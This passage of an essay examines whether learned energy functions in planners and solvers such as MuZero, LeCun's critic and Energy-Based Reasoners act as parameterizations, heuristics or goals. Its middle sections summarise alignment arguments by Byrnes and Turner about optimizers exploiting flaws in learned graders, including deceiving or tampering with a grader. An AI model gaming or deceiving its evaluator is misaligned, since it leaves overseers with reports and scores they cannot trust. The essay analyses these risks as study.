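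In the opening of a real chess game, the search rarely gets near the end, so nearly every score comes from the network. But v is still a heuristic there, because with unlimited time the search would follow every continuation to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, and those results would outweigh the network's estimates. With a learned energy, by contrast, the output of an unlimited search depends entirely on where the energy is lowest.

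### MuZero

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, does not use the game's rules to simulate moves during its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it a second learned component, a dynamics network, which predicts what follows each hypothetical move. MuZero represents positions inside the network as lists of numbers that need not correspond to a legal board. It checks which moves are legal only at the position where the search begins.

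Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the search treats finished positions like any others. It always uses the network's predicted value, and it can continue past the end of a game. To allow this, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result however many moves the search adds.

In the small game tree, MuZero would therefore use the last two columns of the table. If training had worked well, the network would score the checkmate and everything after it close to −1, and MuZero would reject A. If training had not worked for this position, no rule would correct the network's scores.

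This makes MuZero an intermediate case. During training, the results of real games correct v, just as they do in AlphaZero. After training, nothing corrects its estimate of who is winning, but MuZero still sees the real board before each move and starts a new search from it, which corrects its predictions about the position.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues examined how well the network replaces the rules. They trained fairly small MuZero models on five games and added a decoder, which turns the network's internal numbers back into a picture of the game. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the search often went past the end of the game, especially when the end was near or the search was large. In one example, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favored Black.

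They then had the model continue 500 finished games for 100 moves each. The values stayed accurate for about 10 moves. Over those moves, the network had learned a working substitute for the rule that a finished game stays finished.

Guei and colleagues also explain why inaccurate values often do little harm. For each move, the average score equals the move's true value plus the average of the network's errors. Errors in both directions tend to cancel out as the search continues, which seems to have happened in Go. In Pong the values were consistently too high or too low, so averaging did not cancel the errors. An equal error on every move would leave the ranking unchanged, but an error that favors one bad move can make the search choose it.

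Increasing the search beyond 400 simulations per move improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once simulations reached the thousands, possibly because errors built up along the longer predicted sequences.

The original MuZero was more robust. In Go, it matched a search that used a perfect simulator, even with 100 times as much search time per move as in training. Across 57 Atari games, its performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations and then fell only slightly. So a search can do well without access to the standard if training has made the network accurate on the positions the search visits.

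### LeCun's critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design in which the standard is part of the agent and stays there after training. The agent has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which gives each predicted state s a number:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or a low battery. LeCun made it fixed to prevent the agent's behavior from drifting in bad directions. The trainable cost (TC), or critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. LeCun calls their total "energy", although only the TC is learned. A planner uses gradient descent or another search method to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

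To train the critic, the agent stores the states it encounters and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, the critic predicts a later intrinsic cost from an earlier state, and training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual costs.

Suppose the critic gives a low cost to a corridor that leads to a dangerously hot room. If the planner looks far enough ahead, it will reach the hot room in the world model, where the intrinsic cost is high. If it doesn't, the robot will enter the room, the intrinsic cost will rise, and the critic can learn from the mistake. The intrinsic cost plays the same role here as the rules in AlphaZero.

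But LeCun also gives the critic jobs that fit the definition of a heuristic less well. It can direct the agent toward temporary subgoals, and the agent could acquire part of it by watching experts and inferring what objective they seem to be optimizing. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. If the critic learned from experts to favor handling fragile objects gently, that part of it would be an additional standard rather than a prediction of the agent's own discomfort, so an intrinsic cost of zero after a breakage would not show that the critic was wrong.

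### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the idea of steered optimizers, objected that LeCun had left the intrinsic cost largely unspecified. LeCun suggested, for example, that the cost could be low when nearby humans are joyful, but he did not explain how to compute this. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) guessed that people would rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, and a network would learn to predict the ratings. Programmers would then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes acknowledged that LeCun might have had something else in mind.

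In this version of the design, two learned functions have to work in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network must judge scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic must predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes argues that planning makes both problems worse, because a search for low-cost plans also finds plans whose cost the functions underestimate. In one of his examples, an agent that edits films discovers textures that the frozen network scores absurdly well, and wants to watch them on a loop.

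The two networks could have the same architecture and make similar mistakes, but only the critic is a heuristic within the agent. If the critic underestimates the cost of a plan and the agent carries it out, the intrinsic cost can reveal the mistake, though perhaps only after the plan has caused harm. If the frozen network is wrong, the agent has nothing to check it against, because the network's output is part of the intrinsic cost. The designers may regard that output as an estimate of human happiness, but the agent uses it as the standard for correcting the critic.

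LeCun's design is a proposal, and a small planner that he later helped build has no separate intrinsic cost. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained a network to represent states as points, so that the distance between two points approximates how many time steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other, with later steps counting slightly less. The planner looks for actions that bring the predicted state close to the goal.

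Destrade and colleagues' best version succeeded in 96% of trials on a task that required passing through a door in a wall, and in 63% of trials in unfamiliar mazes. They concluded from the failures that the learned distances were inaccurate, probably most of all for states far apart. The researchers could check whether the agent had reached its goal, but the planner could use only the learned distance to evaluate candidates.

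### A predictor with no further standard

Most of the energy-based models in earlier sections are like this planner. For example, a Sudoku model can return the grid with the lowest energy without checking it against the rules of Sudoku.

Suppose a Sudoku program's search finds two grids, one with an energy of 0.2 that has two 7s in the same row, and a correct one with an energy of 0.5. The program returns the first because its energy is lower. If a programmer then adds code that rejects any grid that breaks the rules, the program returns the second. The energy has become a heuristic, although the network hasn't changed. Whether an energy is a heuristic therefore depends partly on the rest of the program.

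The program without the added check is the harder case. Someone could argue that its energy is still only an estimate, because its training was aimed at correct answers. A weather forecast is still a forecast if nobody compares it with the weather. When we say the energy of the first grid is too low, we seem to mean that it misrepresents how good the grid is. Gladstone and colleagues encourage this view by calling their energy a verifier.

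The case for calling the energy a heuristic depends on the training method. Gygli and colleagues trained a network to predict how much a candidate outline overlaps the correct one, so its score is clearly an estimate of a candidate's quality. Unrolled training can produce an energy such as −2xy, which gives the right answers after ten optimization steps but doesn't estimate how good any candidate is.

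The opposing argument is that the function that determines the final choice works as the objective, whatever it was meant to estimate. We can learn the Sudoku energy's purpose from its training history, but the search minimizes energy. As long as the first grid has lower energy than the second, a better search will not make the program prefer the second.

Admittedly, v also determines most of AlphaZero's choices in the opening. But the rules could override v if the search reached the end of a game, whereas nothing could override the energy in the unmodified Sudoku program.

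I think the opposing argument is right about the program as it runs. Its energy may well be an estimate, but it fails the second condition, so it is not a heuristic. The answer changes if "the system" includes the people who maintain it. A company could collect the incorrect grids that users report and retrain the network every month. It would then be using the rules of Sudoku to correct the system between versions, much as MuZero's training uses the results of games to correct its network. Until the next update, the energy alone would still determine every answer.

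### Wanting a thing and wanting a high evaluation of it

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has drawn a related distinction for AI agents. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. They train one component to propose plans and another, the grader, to predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. A perfect proposer searches for the plan with the highest grade. Turner argues that this system is aligned with the grader's evaluations, which is different from wanting diamonds. The proposer would favor a plan that produced no diamonds if it caused the grader to predict a trillion.

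An agent that wanted diamonds could also use a grader, but it would treat the grades as evidence. If it learned that a plan got a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grader, it would have a reason to drop the plan. AlphaZero does something similar when it abandons move A after finding the checkmate. The unmodified Sudoku program can't do this because the energy is its only information about a grid's quality. It is therefore closer to the system that seeks high grades.

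Turner has admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, and he has relied mostly on examples. One objection in the discussion of his argument concerns an AI that really wants diamonds. It runs a huge number of diamond factories and finds that allowing more impurities would make them slightly more efficient, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. Its search for efficiency is, in effect, also a search for errors in its own concept of a diamond, so it is not obvious how it differs from a system with a grader.

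One possible answer is that this AI can check its concept of a diamond against other things it knows about diamonds, much as the network's score for the checkmate corrected its score for move A. This is a weaker check than the rules of chess, because the other knowledge may be wrong in the same way.

Turner's argument also has less force for a Sudoku model than for an agent that acts in the world. An agent might get a high grade by deceiving the grader or tampering with it. The Sudoku search can only change the candidate grid. It cannot change how the energy scores grids, because the network's weights stay fixed during the search, though it can still find a grid that the energy scores too favorably.

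## When is the energy a goal that the system pursues?

The unmodified Sudoku program returns the grid with the lowest energy it can find, and nothing else in the program can change that choice. On the goal reading, the program therefore pursues low energy. But a goal may require more than a criterion for choosing, and researchers disagree about what else it requires.

### Goals and purposes

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what something else optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. By their definition, the Sudoku program has both. Its purpose is to produce correct grids, because training selected it for that, and its goal is low energy, because its loop searches for low energy using a function in the code.

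"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers by their internal workings. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote it, explained on AXRP that two models can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for outputs that do well on an objective and the other follows rules of thumb. The two may then behave very differently in new situations, and nobody could have predicted this from their training behavior alone. With an energy-based model, researchers at least know that there is a search, because they wrote the search procedure.

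But a system may search without having a coherent objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have one, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The energy −2xy is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because it has no lowest point and it is hard to say what descent on it is searching for.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski thought this definition left out an important kind of optimization. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he distinguished selection processes from control processes. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one at the end, so a bad candidate only wastes time. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only one route, so it has to correct its course along the way, and each correction affects what it can do next.

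A missile that steers by formulas instead of searching has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even while it chases an aircraft. Demski thought systems begin to resemble agents at some point before they contain a search.

Conversely, the Sudoku program searches but doesn't control anything. It can change its candidate solution as often as its programmers allow, or discard the result and start again. Gradient descent makes only small changes at each step, but Demski counts such local search as selection too.

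A chess program does both. It selects each move by examining many continuations, but it can't take the move back after playing it. Demski compared the difference to the one between a map and the territory. The search can only find moves that are good according to the program's model of the game, but whether the program wins depends on the real game. He did not consider the distinction precise, and wrote that he was still somewhat confused about it.

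### Movement toward a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (y² − 2)². If someone pauses the program and replaces y with another positive number, the descent still ends at the square root of 2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

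The three ten-step systems all return the correct answer, 2, when x = 1. Suppose someone changes the candidate to 5 after the fifth step. The system with the energy 5(y − 2x)² still returns 2, the one with (y − 3.07x)² / 2 returns about 4.21, and the one with −2xy returns 6. Only the first system has the correct answer as its target.

A disturbed Sudoku search may settle in a different local minimum of the energy. Flint allows for several targets, but if these minima count as targets, some of the targets would be incorrect grids.

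His definition also covers a growing tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and he treats goal-directed agents as a smaller group within optimizing systems. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimization include any system with an attractor, a state or set of states that the system settles into, so they would include a cooling cup of coffee.

Flint described two further properties that help to distinguish the Sudoku program from the coffee. One is duality, which means that we can separate what does the optimizing from what it optimizes. In the Sudoku program, the code and the network optimize the stored candidate, whereas a tree has no such division. The other is retargetability, which means that a tiny physical change can give the system a new target. Reversing one sign in the Sudoku program would make it look for grids with high energy, but no tiny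 change would make a ball roll somewhere else.

Flint also insists on describing targets as physical states. The Sudoku program's target is a set of states in which certain memory cells contain a low-energy grid. The target does not include what happens after someone reads the grid.

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. The Sudoku program easily meets this test, because someone who assumes that its goal is to produce correct grids can predict nearly all of its outputs without knowing anything about energies.

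*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure by comparing two ways of predicting a system's choices. The first is to assume that the system chooses at random. The second is to assume that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the second predicts the choices than the first, at whatever skill level fits best.

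Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The average log probability of its choices is −0.50 if we assume that it wants the cheese and −0.69 if we assume that it moves at random. Its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0.

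The score depends heavily on what the supposed goal is about. A Sudoku energy is about the program's own output, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score is uninformative for goals of this kind. If the possible goals are varied enough, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some goal about its own outputs, so a table of stored answers would score as high as the Sudoku program.

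We could look instead for a goal about something the outputs affect. Suppose a contest pays $100 for each correct grid. We could then predict the program's outputs equally well by assuming that it wants money or that it wants correct grids, although nothing in the program represents the prize. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a false goal can predict behavior well if it happens to accompany the real one. They suggest that changing the situation and observing how the system responds might distinguish the two.

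In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior is compatible with all three. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

This problem is less serious for an energy-based model than for a mouse. If two descriptions of a Sudoku program's goal favor different grids, a researcher can compute the energies of both grids and see which is lower. But comparing energies can't show whether the goal should be about grids or prizes, because the energy function never takes a prize as input.

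### Responding to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse on ice is trying to reach some cheese. It usually goes in the direction it chooses but sometimes slips the other way. If the mouse learned that the ice had changed so that it would usually slip, it would choose the opposite direction. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

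Suppose the organizers of the Sudoku contest start paying only for grids with exactly one mistake. The program keeps returning correct grids, so money was not its goal. No other effect of the grids was its goal either, because the search has no information about what happens to a grid after the program returns it. By this definition, the program as a whole is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues say something similar about thermostats. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most reinforcement learning policies the same way, because a policy stops adapting when training ends.

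Including the training process makes less difference for the Sudoku program than for a reinforcement learning policy. The policy's rewards depend on what its actions cause, so training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The Sudoku program learns from a file of correct solutions, which its outputs don't affect.

Another of their examples, the actor-critic system, closely resembles a hand-written search with a learned energy. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues model them as two agents, with the critic aiming to predict rewards accurately and the actor aiming to get a high score from the critic. If the actions' effects changed but the critic's scores stayed the same, the actor would not change its choice.

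The descent loop is like the actor, because it returns a different grid if someone changes the energy but not if someone changes what the grids cause. So low energy can be the loop's goal within the program, although the program has no goal in the outside world. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that goal-directed behavior can appear at several levels of the same system.

### Answers and futures

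Much of this disagreement comes from what the energy is a function of. In the Sudoku program, it takes a completed grid. In a planner, it can take a predicted future:

E(x, y) = C(M(x, y))

Here x is the current situation, y is a plan, M is a model that predicts the plan's outcome, and C is the cost of that predicted outcome. The same kinds of search can minimize this function, but a plan's energy now depends on its expected effects.

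For example, a delivery robot has to reach a kitchen through door A or door B. At first, A leads to the kitchen and B leads to a stairwell. One program has an energy over answers, which it learned from examples where A was correct. Another has an energy over futures, which is 1 for the kitchen and 5 for the stairwell. Builders then rearrange the corridors so that A leads to the stairwell and B leads to the kitchen, and a programmer updates M.

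| Program | Energy of A | Energy of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy over answers, before the change | 1 | 5 | A |
| Energy over answers, after the change | 1 | 5 | A |
| Energy over futures, before the change | 1 | 5 | A |
| Energy over futures, after the change | 5 | 1 | B |

Before the change, the two programs have the same energies and make the same choice. Afterward, only the program with an energy over futures chooses the right door, and its cost function C is unchanged.

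In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this ability to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior. Psychologists test for it in rats by changing whether a familiar action leads to a reward, for example by moving the water in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old location after little retraining, they take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, the behavior looks like a habit. The program with an energy over answers behaves like the rat with the habit.

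Abel and Ho also expect goals to combine. Suppose a rat can take one route to a large piece of cheese and collect a small blue piece on the way, or take another route and collect a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes might lead it straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning would produce a route to all three. Programmers can similarly add two energies and search for a low total, but this works for Sudoku grids as well as for plans, so it does not distinguish an energy over answers from an energy over futures.

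Whether an output is an answer or an action depends on what the energy measures, not on the output's form. A paragraph of advice is an answer if the energy measures how well it fits the question, but an action if the energy scores a prediction of what the reader will do.

Some energy functions score only candidate actions, but their scores still reflect the actions' consequences. If a game-playing program's energy function is trained on the results of many games to give low energy to moves that tended to win, it contains knowledge of what those moves lead to. But the program can't update this knowledge separately from the energy function, so if the rules changed, someone would have to retrain the function.

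An energy over answers is a goal only in a limited sense, because the loop searches the candidate answers for one with low energy. An energy over futures is closer to what people usually mean by a goal, because the system chooses actions based on their predicted effects.

### Universal Planning Networks

The Universal Planning Networks that Srinivas and colleagues introduced in 2018 fall between these cases. The user provides an image of the desired result, such as a robot arm in a certain position, and the system searches for actions that will produce it:

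1. An encoder converts the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers.
2. A learned model predicts, in the same numerical form, where a candidate plan will lead.
3. The system measures the distance between the prediction and the goal. This distance is the energy.
4. Gradient descent works back through the model and adjusts the actions to reduce the distance.

The system repeats the prediction and adjustment a fixed number of times. Since its energy depends on a predicted future, it appears to choose actions for their consequences.

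But this depends on whether the model's predictions match what would actually happen. Training compares the planned actions with a demonstrator's. Because this is unrolled training, the loss can be low even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the descent ends with the right actions. The predicted future could then be as far off as the minimum at 3.07x.

The user also sets only part of the goal. The user chooses the image, but the encoder determines which differences between images count. Suppose the user wants a red block on a shelf, and color never mattered in the demonstrations. The encoder may then encode red and blue blocks identically, so a plan that puts the blue block there would appear to achieve the goal perfectly.

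Training therefore leaves the network with a way of interpreting goal images, and the particular goal changes with each request. MacDermott and colleagues note that a measure of goal-directedness has to take such instructions into account. An observer who ignored the images would see a system that went to a different place each time for no apparent reason.

### The maze planner

Destrade and colleagues' January 2026 planner is a clearer example of an energy over futures. It minimizes a learned distance to the goal. It learned from random movements, with no demonstrations of how to reach a goal, so it could not have learned its routes by imitation.

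In the best version, the researchers trained the distance function first and then trained a model to predict the result of each action. The search is hand-written but does not use gradient descent. It samples many variations of a plan, starting with 2,000, and favors those that the model predicts will end near the goal. It repeats this as the agent moves.

In Demski's terms, this is a controller with a selection process inside it. It also fits Flint's description, because the planner could make a new plan from wherever the agent ended up if someone pushed it off its route.

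Whether the planner meets Kenton and colleagues' condition depends on what changes. The planner receives an image of the maze, so it can respond to walls in new places, and the researchers tested it on layouts absent from its training data. But if someone reversed the controls, so that a command to go left moved the agent right, the model would keep predicting the old effects, and the planner would choose bad actions until someone retrained the model. The distances could stay the same, because two places would still be the same number of steps apart.

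The planner failed in 37% of the unfamiliar mazes, but it may still have been trying to reach the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal.

Destrade and colleagues suggest two reasons why the learned distances were inaccurate for states far apart. The training data covered few of the possible combinations of distant states. Also, because later steps count for less, the correct distance hardly changes from one faraway state to the next, so small errors can hide which one is closer to the goal. The learned distances may therefore give the planner little guidance about which way to go when it is far from its goal.

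### Does the objective separate from the rest?

It is hard to say whether an inaccurate distance is a fault in the planner's ability or in its objective. Some alignment researchers doubt that capable systems will divide into abilities and an objective. Humans, for example, have broad abilities but do not seem to have one fixed objective. Someone may want a family and later decide that public service would be more fulfilling. It isn't obvious whether their objective changed or they wanted fulfillment all along. If a trained AI system is similar, there may be no single answer to what it would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

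This objection is weaker when the architecture imposes the division. An energy-based model determines which of any two candidates has lower energy for any input, even one unlike anything in the training data. A person asked to compare two possible lives might have no definite answer.

Programmers can separate two components without controlling what each one learns. In the maze planner, two places on opposite sides of a wall can be close together in the image but many steps apart. The learned distance has to reflect the wall, so it contains information about how to get around the maze as well as about the destination. If someone moves the wall, the correct distances change even though the destination doesn't. Destrade and colleagues deliberately made the distance reflect walls because a simpler distance could leave the planner stuck in local minima.

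A predictive model can also have the same effect as an objective. Suppose a robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot will fall whenever it goes near the stairs. The robot will avoid the stairs, just as it would if its cost function penalized going near them. In a Universal Planning Network, the same imitation loss trains both the model and the encoder, so either one could learn to produce this behavior.

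Training the components separately reduces this problem, and it also improved performance in Destrade and colleagues' experiments. When they trained the components together, the success rate fell from 96% to 85% on one version of the wall task and from 63% to 43% in the mazes. These are small systems, and the experiments measured success, not how clearly the objective was separated from everything else.

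Richard Ngo questions whether a numerical score is the right way to represent a goal. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he gives the example of someone who wants to build a great cathedral. They may know how to bring the building closer to their ideal without being able to score every other cathedral they could have built. He suggests such a goal is more like a model of how the world should be, which is most useful when the person is already close to achieving it.

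A learned energy function scores every candidate, but training may make those scores reliable only near good answers. This seems to be true of the maze planner's distances.

The division into an objective and an ability also becomes less useful when another learned system proposes the candidates. Suppose a language model writes 16 plans and a short program returns the one with the lowest energy. If the language model never writes a plan that includes asking a person for permission, the program can't return one, however low its energy would be. The choice therefore depends on the language model as well as the energy, and the language model's own behavior may not divide into an objective and an ability.

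## Which tests would tell the three readings apart?

The three readings predict different results when a researcher interferes with a system that already gives good answers. The researcher could change only the search, change only the energy function, or use the energy function for a task it wasn't trained for. The table lists seven such tests.

| Test | Parameterization reading | Heuristic reading | Goal reading |
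|---|---|---|---|
| Change the number or size of steps | Answers get worse | The search still settles on low-energy answers | Same as the heuristic reading |
| Start the search elsewhere | Answers shift with the starting point | Most searches end at the same few answers | Same as the heuristic reading |
| Replace the search algorithm | The new search returns different, worse answers | A good new search finds the same answers | Same as the heuristic reading |
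| Disturb the candidate midway | The disturbance carries through to the answer | The search recovers | Same as the heuristic reading |
| Choose among finished candidates by energy | No better than choosing at random | Better than choosing at random | Better only if the goal agrees with the task |
| Add a second energy | Answers suit neither energy | Answers do well on both | Same as the heuristic reading |
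| Edit the energy | Answers do not follow the edit in any consistent way | Answers follow the edit until a further standard corrects them | Answers follow the edit |

The three ten-step systems show how some of these tests work. With x = 1, each system starts at 0, takes steps of size 0.1 and returns 2.

| Change | (y − 3.07)² / 2 | −2y | 5(y − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Halve the step size | 1.23 | 1 | 2.00 |
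| Start at 1 | 2.35 | 3 | 2 |
| Try every value from 0 to 10 and keep the lowest | 3.07 | 10 | 2 |
| Add (y − 2)² / 2 to the energy | 2.26 | 2.61 | 2 |

In the last row, the added energy pushes the candidate past 2 in the first two systems, even though that energy is lowest at 2 and all three systems were already returning 2. Training had made the slopes along the path in those two systems add up to exactly the total needed to reach 2, and the new energy adds its own slopes to that total.

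### How Energy-Based Reasoners work

The Energy-Based Reasoners of Chen and colleagues are a good system to test because their training removed the best-known reasons for the learned energy function to depend on one particular search.

In these models, the candidate is an internal state with 256 numbers for each cell of a Sudoku. A small transformer takes the puzzle and this state as input and computes one number per cell. The energy is the sum of those numbers. At each step, the program adds random noise to the state, moves it down the energy gradient and rescales it to a fixed length. A simple readout then turns the state into digits.

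During training, the search runs in up to four segments. The first has 7 to 15 steps and the others have 15 to 21. The program draws the number of steps and the step size at random. At the end of each segment, the loss compares the digits from the last seven steps with the correct solution.

A second part of the loss, the convergence loss, ties settling down to being right. It measures r, the average change in the state over the last steps as a fraction of the state's size, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

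p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.25 − r) / 0.05))

A state that still changes by 10% per step gets a score p of 0.95, and one that changes by 40% gets 0.05. Training treats p as a prediction that the answer is correct. If the answer is correct, the loss is 0.05 for a 10% change and 3.05 for a 40% change. If the answer is wrong, these losses are reversed.

### Changing the steps, the start and the state

In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) warned that IREM, which they trained with only a few search steps, could give worse answers when its search ran longer. To address this, they added a replay buffer, which stores finished candidates so that some later searches can start from them. Training then covers the later parts of a long search without running the whole search at once. In use, the system stops searching once the energy no longer changes. On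 a shortest-path task, IREM's error rose from 0.027 to 0.046 when the graphs were larger than those in training, while a feedforward network's rose from 0.12 to 1.41.

Energy-Based Reasoners also tolerate much longer searches than those used in training, which never ran more than 78 steps on a puzzle. The program can run 64 segments of 21 steps, or 1,344 steps in total. On Sudoku-Extreme, a single search solved 92.0% of the puzzles after 8 segments, 96.8% after 16, 98.7% after 32 and 99.4% after 64. Most puzzles need far fewer segments. When Chen and colleagues stopped each search once the slope was small enough, the searches averaged 5.6 segments and accuracy stayed the same.

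Whether extra descent steps help depends on how the model was trained. Gladstone and colleagues tested their Energy-Based Transformer on sequences of brackets that have to close in the right order, which were unlike its training text. Extra steps improved its perplexity by 7.2%. They didn't help when the model was trained with a fixed number of steps, and they made perplexity 1.5% worse when it was trained with a fixed step size.

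There is less evidence about starting points and disturbances. An Energy-Based Reasoner starts each search from fresh random noise, so its high accuracy shows that the answer rarely depends on the start. The noise added at each step is also a small disturbance. In the Sudoku model, its scale falls from 0.4 to 0.05 over the search, while the numbers in the state have a typical size of 1. The search recovers from these disturbances, but training included the same kind of noise.

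These results are only limited evidence against the parameterization reading, because systems with no energy function can pass the same tests. In a comparison that Chen and colleagues reproduce, TRM, a small recurrent network that computes its next internal state directly, improved its accuracy on the same Sudokus from 79.3% after 8 iterations to 92.1% after 320. On the shortest-path task, a recurrent network without an energy function did no worse on larger graphs than on small ones, though its error was higher than IREM's on both.

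Varying the steps and the starting point, and disturbing the system, therefore test whether it has stable answers. Stability alone doesn't show that a system has an objective, since a cooling cup of coffee also has a stable end state. If a system fails these tests, its energy probably has no meaning apart from the search it was trained with. If it passes, the energy might explain the stability, or it might just be one way to describe a stable network.

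### Taking the energy away

A more direct test is to remove the energy and see how the system performs without it. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of their model and its training, but had the network compute the next state directly instead of computing an energy and following its slope. They also tried several other changes. The table gives the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles each version solved with one search and with five, based on one training run per version.

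| Version | One search | Five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 98.96 | 99.79 |
| Direct update instead of an energy | 60.05 | 76.59 |
| Fixed step size | 97.59 | 99.39 |
| No convergence loss | 45.32 | 63.12 |
| Learned stopping component instead of the convergence loss | 92.42 | 95.56 |

(The standard model here is slightly weaker than the final one. The final version runs two searches on each training puzzle and learns from whichever came closer to the solution, which raised the accuracy of a single search to 99.36%.)

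The fall from 98.96% to 60.05% shows that the energy is important in this model, but not that recurrent models in general need one. Chen and colleagues point out that removing the energy does not turn their model into TRM, which is larger and has a different internal state and stopping rule. Trained with its own method, TRM solves 87.4% of these puzzles. EqR, which learns states that attract the search but has no energy function, solves 93.0% with one sample and 99.8% with 128. Looped Flows, another recurrent model without an energy, solves 97.9% with one sample.

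So part of the reason the direct update did badly is probably that Chen and colleagues had designed the training for descent on an energy. Each descent step also takes more computation, because it runs the network forward and then backward to find the slope, while a direct update only runs it forward.

Removing the convergence loss lowered accuracy even more than removing the energy did, but it also removed the training signal for when a search has finished. Accuracy recovered to 92.42% when a learned stopping component replaced the convergence loss, so most of the drop came from losing that signal.

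The parameterization reading is consistent with all of these numbers, since a good restriction on the layers can make a network easier to train. Removing the energy shows that it is useful, but we need other tests to show whether its values mean anything.

### Choosing by energy

The energy's values matter most directly when a program runs several searches and keeps the result with the lowest energy. A search that only follows the energy's slope never uses those values, so if the energy were only a way of writing the network's layers, there would be no reason for its values to rank finished answers correctly.

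In Energy-Based Reasoners, choosing the lowest-energy result from only three searches raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 99.41% to 99.85%. This was nearly as accurate as choosing with the answer key. It also beat two other rules that Chen and colleagues tried, which were choosing the result with the smallest slope and choosing the one that had changed least in its final steps.

The loss did not directly train the value of the energy. Both parts of the loss depend only on where the descent goes and whether it stops, which depend on the energy's slopes, so adding 100 to every energy would leave the loss unchanged. No term required correct states to have lower energy than wrong ones, but they usually did.

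The convergence loss may explain why the energy ranks correct answers lower than wrong ones. It penalizes a search for settling at a wrong answer, so training tends to leave a downhill path out of wrong answers and make the search settle at correct ones. If a path leads downhill from a wrong answer to a correct one, the correct answer has lower energy. If this explanation is right, the ranking is a by-product of making the search work from many different states, but it is still a property of the energy, and a program can use it for a new purpose.

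Gladstone and colleagues call their energy a verifier, and they tested it in the same way. Their model predicts one token at a time, and each candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token. On the bracket sequences, extra steps improved perplexity by 7.2% alone and by 18.7% when combined with choosing the lowest-energy candidate. Choosing the best of five candidates improved results by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% once the model had seen more data.

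With a fixed step size in training, the combined improvement was only 0.2%. The architecture and the method of choosing candidates were the same, but the energy was almost useless as a verifier. So "verifier" accurately describes some learned energies but not others. The parameterization reading fits the fixed-step version fairly well but the standard version badly.

Gladstone and colleagues report that even the standard version struggles when the data have many separate kinds of good answers, as when a model has to generate images of a given class. They suspect this is because their training assumes an energy landscape with a single valley.

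A defender of the parameterization reading could reply that ordinary networks can also evaluate their own answers. PTRM, a version of TRM with added randomness, uses a learned stopping component to choose among 100 results and solves 98.8% of the puzzles. But that component is a separate output with its own training, whereas an Energy-Based Reasoner uses one function both to move the candidate and to rank the results. If following that function's slope leads toward good answers and its value identifies them, then describing it as a score for candidates explains two facts that would otherwise be unrelated.

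### Adding energies together

Adding energies is a harder test, because the sum defines layers that training may never have scored. If an energy is only a set of layers tuned for one task, there is no reason to expect the sum of two energies to work.

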